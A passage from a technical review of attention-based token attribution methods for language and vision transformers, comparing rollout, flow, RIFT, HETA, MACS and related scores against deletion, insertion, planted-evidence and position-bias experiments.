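| Two records | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
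| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the nine datasets, while those of the three other scores never exceeded 0.37. Distance did well on the two-record questions because the relevant records usually came just before the question.

Flow ranked the 12 words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, although the words' true effects had almost no relation to their position. In an earlier set of prompts, the researchers cut off the attention graph after different numbers of layers. After two layers, rollout still favoured recent tokens, with a correlation of 0.59 between score and closeness to the output. At full depth, it favoured earlier tokens, and the correlation was −0.66.

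RIFT took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds to score a whole prompt. Replacing each token in a Wikipedia prompt once and measuring the effect took 4.4 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds with Llama.

Much of RIFT's success comes from separating relevant words from filler. On the made-up records, a score that only marked the words in the relevant records would have beaten RIFT, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although those effects were small and noisy. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT did somewhat better than a score that marked the answer and the words that shared its sentence and question (0.68 and 0.67, against 0.61 and 0.60).

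The tests were also narrow. No prompt had more than 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and the Wikipedia set included only questions the models answered correctly. Jin and colleagues did not test versions of rollout and flow that correct for position.

### Why might one path be enough?

The best path predicts influence better than the sum of all paths. This is odd because the sum is correct in the simplified model behind rollout, where every layer only averages hidden states. Jin and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, that content mostly travels along a few strong paths.

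The routes give some support for it. In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, the best path from the token containing the answer moved between positions only once. It stayed at the answer's position for many layers, then jumped to the last position and stayed there. In the Qwen3 models, the jump on made-up records usually happened at the same depth, such as layer 20 of 28. The researchers didn't check whether the models actually read the answer at that layer.

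The best path usually has one jump, which suggests a simpler score, the largest attention weight from the last position to a token in any layer. This score came close to RIFT for the Qwen3 base model but did significantly worse in eight of the nine datasets.

Rollout gives such short paths very little weight. With a residual weight of 0.5, the number of attention steps on a path is distributed like the number of heads in 28 coin tosses, so the average is 14. Paths that use attention in one layer and the residual connection in the other 27 together get 28/2²⁸ of the total weight, or about one ten-millionth. With a residual weight of 0.9, they would get 16 percent.

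Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, split rollout by the number of attention steps in each path. They suggest that paths with very many steps may add little that is specific to the text, because an image classifier identified the text better from maps built from only a few steps than from full rollout maps. They trained the classifier on maps from several models and tested it on a model it hadn't seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the text from 27.9 percent of full rollout maps, compared with 52.6 percent of maps built from paths with one attention step and 76.5 percent of those with three.

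Liang and colleagues attribute the sameness of full rollout maps to attention sinks. These are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Heads usually copy little from a sink, as the contribution weights of Llama-3.1-8B's first token showed. But rollout counts the attention to sinks in full and passes it on through every later layer.

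Many of the long paths may also carry little information. In research on graph neural networks, over-squashing is the loss of information when messages from many nodes have to fit into one fixed-size vector. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to decoders. *RIFT* cites this paper for the claim that early tokens have more paths to the last position, while *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that the influence of distant tokens becomes very weak. Both claims can be true if distant tokens have many paths and each path carries almost no information.

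According to *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), the bias created by the mask can even make the last token's representations collapse for some distinct texts. Those representations would still differ slightly, as Nikolaou's theorem guarantees.

Lan and colleagues argue that rollout blurs its result by adding up many of these weak signals. Using Llama 3.1-8B, they tested how well several scores found the answers to 350 questions within a text. On a measure where random scores got 0.113, rollout got 0.147 and their own method got 0.601. For each token, their method takes the strongest attention weight from the output position in every layer and multiplies these weights together, so it never follows an indirect path between input tokens. Its higher score fits the hypothesis that direct reading matters most, at least when a model copies an answer from its prompt.

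### Do early tokens really matter more?

Other researchers treat the bias towards early tokens as a real property of decoders. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a decoder with attention but no residual connections, the product of the attention patterns gives all its weight to the first token as depth increases. Under their assumptions, the weight on token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most

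$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^{t}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $\epsilon$. The reason is that every position can reach back to the first token, directly or through others, and softmax never cuts a link completely. The same happens more slowly when each position can read only a fixed number of preceding tokens. If all positions can read a prefix of several tokens, the weight goes to the whole prefix. This matches where other researchers have found attention sinks.

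Many models weaken attention to distant tokens. ALiBi, a common scheme, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for each extra position of distance. Wu and colleagues show that the product of the attention patterns then behaves like the number of paths times $e^{-m(t-s)}$. With $L$ layers, this product is largest about $L/(e^m-1)$ positions back. For $m = 0.5$, that is 43 positions with 28 layers and 86 with 56 layers, so adding layers still moves the peak towards the start.

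They also tested behaviour directly by training small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, but deeper networks still did better when it came early. This suggests that the bias isn't just a result of how researchers compute attributions.

Adding residual connections changes the prediction. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analysed decoders before training, when each position attends about equally to itself and all earlier positions. The first tokens have a large influence because many paths lead from them to the output, and the last token does because the residual connection carries it forward at its own position. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage, so a graph of influence against position is U-shaped.

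In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, Chowdhury measured influence by how strongly the final hidden state responded to small changes in each embedding. The measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. Influence at the peaks was about 100 times that at the lowest point. In the trained model, with influence averaged over 200 texts, the ratio was about 1,000, and there were extra spikes where one document ended and another began.

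Chowdhury describes the middle of the sequence as a "factorial dead zone" in which influence shrinks with $(L-1)!$, but that rate applies to a network without residual connections. With residual connections, a middle token can reach the output through a single attention step, and the contribution from that path contains no factorial. A factor of 100 is far smaller than the 23! that the factorial rate would suggest for $L = 24$.

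Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten trained decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Instead of a fixed residual weight, they measured how much attention adds in each layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{\|x+a\| + \|a\| - \|x\|}{2\,\|x+a\|}$$

Here $x$ is the old hidden states, $a$ is the attention output, and $\lambda$ is the weight for attention. $\lambda$ is attention's Shapley value in a game with two players, $x$ and $a$, divided by the length of $x+a$. The value of a group of players is the length of their sum. If the lengths of $x$, $a$ and $x+a$ are 10, 2 and 10.5, then $\lambda$ is 0.12.

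The table compares rollout with the measured influence of each position, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. It gives the average distance the scores would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. Blank-out means setting a token's embedding to zero.

| Residual weight in rollout | Distance to gradient influence | Distance to blank-out influence |
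|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Rollout with measured weights matches the truth well. Standard rollout, which uses a fixed weight of 0.5, is almost as far from the truth as rollout with no residual connection, because it puts nearly everything on the first token. On longer texts of 2,048 tokens, the fixed weight did nearly as well as the measured weights for two of the 7-billion-parameter models, but much worse for most of the others.

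Herasimchyk and colleagues also show that, under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers grows without limit. If the sum stays finite, every position keeps some of its own weight. A fixed weight of 0.5 therefore guarantees collapse in a deep enough model, while small measured weights can postpone or prevent it.

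A further test made the attention output 20 percent weaker or stronger in every layer of six models. Rollout correctly predicted whether influence would move towards or away from the start and the end in all 24 comparisons, but the changes were generally smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Average positions and particular words

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence over many texts, while Jin and colleagues ranked the words within a text. Suppose that position alone can triple a word's influence, and that in each text, one word at a random place matters 20 times as much as the others. Averaging over 1,000 texts would show the effect of position but hide the important word, since it is somewhere different each time. Ranking the words within one text would mostly show the important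 word.

For the five ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues computed the attention weights from the mask and the distance penalty alone, without using the words, and rollout still matched the average influence. This is good evidence that position has a real effect on average, but scores computed this way differ between "key" and "cabinets" only because of their places in the sentence.

The changes to the input also differ. Replacing one letter in a record with another leaves a normal prompt, while setting an embedding to zero creates an input unlike anything in training. Gradients measure the effect of only very small changes. When Jin and colleagues used gradients to measure influence, rollout matched or beat RIFT on two of the Qwen3 models. They also took their 12 words from the records, passages and filler, which presumably left out the first and last tokens of the prompt, where the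 U-shape is highest.

Standard rollout exaggerates the average influence of the first token and gives little help in finding the words that matter in a particular text. It isn't clear whether rollout with measured weights would find those words any better, because the RIFT experiments included only the standard version.

### Correcting for position

For decoders, Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising by the receptive field, the set of positions from which a node can receive information. One way would be to divide each rollout score by the score the same position would get with uniform attention. In the three-token decoder, uniform attention would give 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Dividing by these gives 0.67, 1.80 and 0.81, so token 2 stands out and token 3 no longer benefits from being last.

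Metzger and colleagues normalised attention flow in decoders so that it wouldn't depend on position. They say that the flow was biased towards tokens predicted later before this correction, which is the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema expected. They also say that decoders give the flow network a very different shape.

A normalised score instead measures whether a token received more weight than its position would predict. If position has a real effect on influence, normalising removes that effect too. This may suit someone looking for the important words in a text, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a model neglects the middle of a long document.

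The correction may leave little of the flow score. In the Qwen3 model where a token's flow is the sum of last-layer weights from its position onwards, subtracting the next token's score leaves only the token's own last-layer weight, which is the raw attention (with the residual correction) that flow was meant to improve on.

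## How well do the scores predict the effect of changing a token?

Some scores predict the effect of changing a token fairly well, but which ones do best depends on whether researchers delete the token, blank it out or swap it for a similar one. A score that predicts the effect of one of these changes may fail to predict the effect of another. Each type of experiment also has its own flaws, so a poor match between a score and the measured effect doesn't always mean that the score is wrong.

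### Changing one token at a time

The most direct test changes one token at a time and compares each effect with the token's score. This defines a token's contribution as the effect of removing it. In "the key to the cabinets", deleting "key" leaves "the to the cabinets", which is ungrammatical and moves the later tokens to new positions. Replacing "key" with a blank marker, as Abnar and Zuidema did, keeps the positions, but part of the effect may come from damaging the text rather than losing the word. Researchers can retrain the model on damaged inputs, but then they are testing a different model. Replacing "key" with "keys" avoids the damage but tests only the difference between those two words.

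Redundant tokens are a problem for all three versions. If removing either "dull" or "boring" alone from a film review changes nothing, a method that gives credit to both words will look wrong.

Noise in the measured effects also limits how well any score can predict them. In the tests of RIFT, the effects of two different replacements of the same word had a correlation of 0.62 on the simplest questions. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, even a perfect score would have a correlation of about √0.62, or 0.79, with the effect of a single replacement and 0.87 with the average effect of two. RIFT's correlation of 0.55 on those questions therefore looks better than it would if a correlation of 1 were possible.

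### Removing tokens in order of score

Many studies instead use a deletion test, which removes tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with all the tokens removed and restores them in the same order. A ranking does well on deletion if its top tokens include a group the model can't do without, and on insertion if they include a group that is enough by itself. Studies usually report the area under the curve of the output as tokens are removed or restored.

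The two tests can favour different rankings of the same words. Suppose a model's negative rating has strength 1 if a review contains "dull" or "boring", plus 0.2 if it contains "slow". The table gives the areas as fractions of the full rating.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "dull", "boring", "slow" | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| "dull", "slow", "boring" | 0.78 | 0.78 |
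| "slow", "dull", "boring" | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The second ranking is the best at insertion and the worst at deletion. The third is the ranking we would get by removing each word on its own and measuring the exact effect, since only removing "slow" has an effect. It does worse on both tests than the first ranking, which follows the Shapley values.

Removing many tokens also damages the input more than removing one, so the result can depend on what replaces them. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four image classifiers on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from gradients at a late layer, for the other three. When they set the deleted regions to zero, the deletion area was 0.211 for ViT-Tiny and 0.432 to 0.525 for the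 others. When they blurred the regions instead, the order reversed.

This experiment varies both the model and the method, so it can't show that rollout is better than Grad-CAM for a given model. Jia and colleagues also scored regions in all four models by masking random parts of the image and recording the output. These scores gave a deletion area of about 0.1 for every model, which is lower, and so better, than the areas for rollout and Grad-CAM. But scores that come from masking have an advantage in a masking test.

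### Planting known evidence

A third kind of test uses texts in which someone has marked the relevant tokens, and checks whether those tokens get high scores. This comes closest to testing provenance, or where the information came from. It doesn't require damaging the input, but it assumes that the model used the marked evidence. If the model answered from memory or from a different clue, a correct attribution would look wrong.

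Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, compared attention-based scores with the words that trained annotators had highlighted in biased news sentences. No method was consistently best across the BERT and RoBERTa models they trained. (Their formula for rollout multiplies the layers in reverse order, which generally gives different scores, though this may be a misprint.) They also trained some models to put attention on the highlighted words. Such training can improve attention's agreement with the annotators without showing that the classifier relies on those words, so they tested this reliance separately by masking the words and then restoring the outputs of individual attention heads.

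Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 texts that each combine an irrelevant story passage, a science passage containing an answer, and a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the researchers kept only those that both marked. Two human experts checked 200 of the texts. They found that about 93 percent of the marked tokens were relevant and that the models had missed about 12 percent of the relevant tokens.

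A method's result on this test is the share of attribution on the marked tokens minus the share on the story. The shares sum to 1, so the result can't be higher than 1. But the paper reports values up to 5.10 for its own method, HETA. These must be on another scale, and it isn't clear what the size of HETA's lead means.

### What HETA adds to rollout

HETA combines a version of rollout with two measures of how the output responds to a token. For a decoder that is about to produce a particular target word, the score of token $i$ is

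$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. The three other terms are:

- $M_i$ is the gate. For every head, it multiplies the rollout weight from token $i$ to the output position by the size of the vector that the value path produces from that token. It adds up the results and rescales them so that all tokens' gates sum to 1.
- $S_i$ is the curvature, which comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the target word's log-probability. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes, so it can be large where the gradient itself is near zero.
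- $I_i$ is the effect of masking the token. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's predictions with and without the token. If masking changes the probabilities of two possible words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, $I_i$ is about 0.37.

The gate multiplies everything else, so a token that rollout underrates can get a low score even if masking it has a large effect. None of the terms can be negative, so HETA doesn't distinguish tokens that support the target word from tokens that oppose it.

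The curvature term may not capture interactions as intended. If the log-probability were the product *ab*, the mixed second derivative would be 1, and the second derivatives with respect to *a* alone and *b* alone would be 0. The paper's appendix defines $S_i$ using all second derivatives that involve a token, so *a* and *b* would each get a value of 1. But the estimator in the main text keeps only a token's second derivatives with itself, so both would get 0.

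Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four decoders with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One of their measures, Soft-NC, is based on how much the model's predictions shift when they perturb the input according to the scores. On LongRA, a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, compared with 2.05 for the next best method and 0.41 for rollout. On a deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA's lead was much smaller. It scored 44.0 and rollout scored 41.3 (higher is better in this version).

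Combining the three terms seems to matter more than any single term. On average across the datasets, the gate alone scored 3.12 on Soft-NC, the curvature 2.89 and the masking effect 2.23, while all three together scored 9.78. The curvature and masking effect together scored 4.31.

However, some of the paper's other figures are odd. Rollout gets exactly −1.48 on all three datasets with Llama-3.1-70B. The paper also reports a runtime of 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with GPT-J, or less than half a second per text. By a rough calculation, masking every token in turn would take several seconds per text on the same graphics card, so the reported time probably doesn't cover the full method.

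### Where the order of the methods changes

Yuan and colleagues provide an outside test of HETA in their September 2026 paper on VTRACE, their method for models that reason about images. They had Qwen3-VL-8B answer questions from six benchmarks and kept each response fixed. They then blurred parts of the image, in some tests also replacing words of the question with padding, and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original response. The table gives the average areas over the six benchmarks.

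| | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

When only the image changed, rollout did better than HETA on all six benchmarks in both tests. When the text changed too, rollout did better at insertion on five benchmarks and HETA did better at deletion on five. Redundancy could explain part of this, as in the example with "dull" and "boring". Neighbouring parts of an image often show the same object, so masking one at a time, as HETA does, may have little effect.

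VTRACE adds up direct links and paths through the generated text, then adjusts the balance between image and text. To set this balance, it replaces the image alone, the text alone, and then both with padding, and records how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 3, 4 and 5, the Shapley values are 2 for the image and 3 for the text, so the image tokens get 40 percent of the total score.

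The test also replaces text with padding, so this adjustment gives VTRACE some information about the test in advance. The advantage is probably small, because removing the adjustment lowered insertion with image and text only from 0.610 to 0.602, while leaving out the indirect paths lowered it to 0.470. The adjustment can't affect the image-only results, because it doesn't change the order of the image tokens.

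The order of methods also changes between planted evidence and removal. Lan and colleagues tested their attention consistency method, called MACS, both ways. Apart from a small correction for words already generated, its score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = \prod_{l} \big(0.8\, \max_h a_{ti}^{l,h} + 0.2\big)$$

where $t$ is the position that produces the next word. The 0.2 keeps one layer with no attention to a token from reducing its whole score to zero. For the removal test, they blocked attention to up to 20 percent of the tokens in Llama 3.1-8B, which leaves the positions unchanged. They compared the damage to the response from blocking the highest-scoring tokens first with the damage from blocking the lowest-scoring ones first.

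| | Finding the marked answer | Blocking attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

AtMan, which scores tokens by changing the attention they receive, was about twice as good as rollout at finding the answer. It was slightly worse on the blocking test, but the margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally good there. The answer-finding test uses whichever step of the generated response gives the best result, which can't help AtMan because it provides only one set of scores for the whole response. MACS and AttnLRP did about equally well at removal, but MACS slowed text generation by 23 percent and AttnLRP by 53 percent.

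The methods' ranking depends on the task and the measure in the HETA experiments too. With GPT-J on LongRA, integrated gradients beat rollout on Soft-NC by 1.87 to 0.41, but rollout was slightly ahead on the deletion test, by 41.3 to 40.8. On WikiBio, where the model continues short biographies, rollout's Soft-NC of 1.91 was second only to HETA's. Rollout also came second to HETA with two of the other three models, but it came last with Llama-3.1-70B.

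Rollout can also work better when it uses fewer layers. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a small vision transformer to decide which parts of a compressed image to send to a larger one. They report that rollout over a selected range of layers estimated relevance better than full rollout, the last layer's attention or attention weighted by gradients. Their goal is for the larger model to classify the image correctly, so success shows that the scores are useful for that purpose, but not necessarily that they explain the small model's own prediction.

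### When the model already knows the answer

If a model learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it from the prompt may not change the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about a function in an old version of a programming library. The documentation in the prompt supports the answer, but it gets a low score if the model already learned the answer in training. A system that discards low-scoring sources would then remove the evidence the user needs to check the answer.

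Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods to three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, before and after training each model on a collection of passages. These methods mostly score whole passages instead of tokens. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with three passages from the training collection and three from a collection kept out of training.

Three of the methods score a passage by how removing text affects the probability of the response, and their scores tended to fall after training. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares hidden states, and its scores changed only slightly. The rankings of the passages changed for all four methods. The agreement between rankings before and after training was 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top places. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.31 on this measure. Some of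 the disagreement may be noise, since ContextCite, one of the four, removes text at random.

Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training collection. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This is unsurprising because a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already contains the information in it.

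They call the changed scores unfaithful, arguing that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That seems wrong if the scores are meant to predict the effect of removing the passage. If the model no longer needs the passage, the score should fall. The lower score is misleading for someone who wants to know which passage supports the answer, but no measurement of the model's dependence on the text can fully replace reading the passage to find that out.

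Passages can make each other redundant even if the model has not yet learned their content. For Qwen3-32B, providing only the passage that TracLLM ranked highest recovered 86 percent of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage lost only 25 percent of the gain, because the other passages supplied much of the same information.

### Does passing one test validate a method?

A high score on one of these tests arguably shows only that the method fits that test's definition of contribution, since the tests often resemble the methods that do best on them. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of passages, and in experiments by Trinh and colleagues it did best on a measure of how well scores predict such effects. With Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.39 for TokenShapley. But TokenShapley beat ContextCite for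 Qwen3-8B on a measure that combines accuracy on the cybersecurity questions with stable rankings, when both selected three passages. The two measures used different datasets, which may account for part of the change. HETA has a similar advantage in removal tests because one of its terms comes from masking.

The best reply is that this objection doesn't apply to scores calculated without any intervention. MACS uses only attention weights, so its construction doesn't guarantee that blocking its top tokens will damage the response. When blocking them does damage the response, that is evidence that the scores have identified something the model uses. Many users also want to know the effect of a particular change, such as removing a document from a prompt, and for them a test of that change is the right one.

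A user who knows which change matters can make it and rerun the model, but doing this for thousands of tokens or many combinations takes a lot of compute. A score that predicts the results well with little compute is useful in those cases, as long as it also works for texts and changes on which nobody has tested it.

Experiments can partly show how well a score that predicts the effects of one intervention will predict those of another. Pramanik and colleagues compared several rankings with the effects of patching, in which they replaced a token's contribution to the output position with one from a reference run. With GPT-J, the rank correlation was 0.78 for HETA and 0.49 for rollout. It was 0.62 for a ranking based only on another intervention, so the two interventions agree only moderately. A single score could still predict both, since one midway between them could have a correlation of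 about 0.9 with each.

A successful test therefore seems to validate a method for the kind of change tested, and a method that passes several tests that differ from its own calculation seems to deserve more trust. Passing these tests still doesn't validate the scores as shares of credit, because such shares can be correct without matching the effect of removing any one token.
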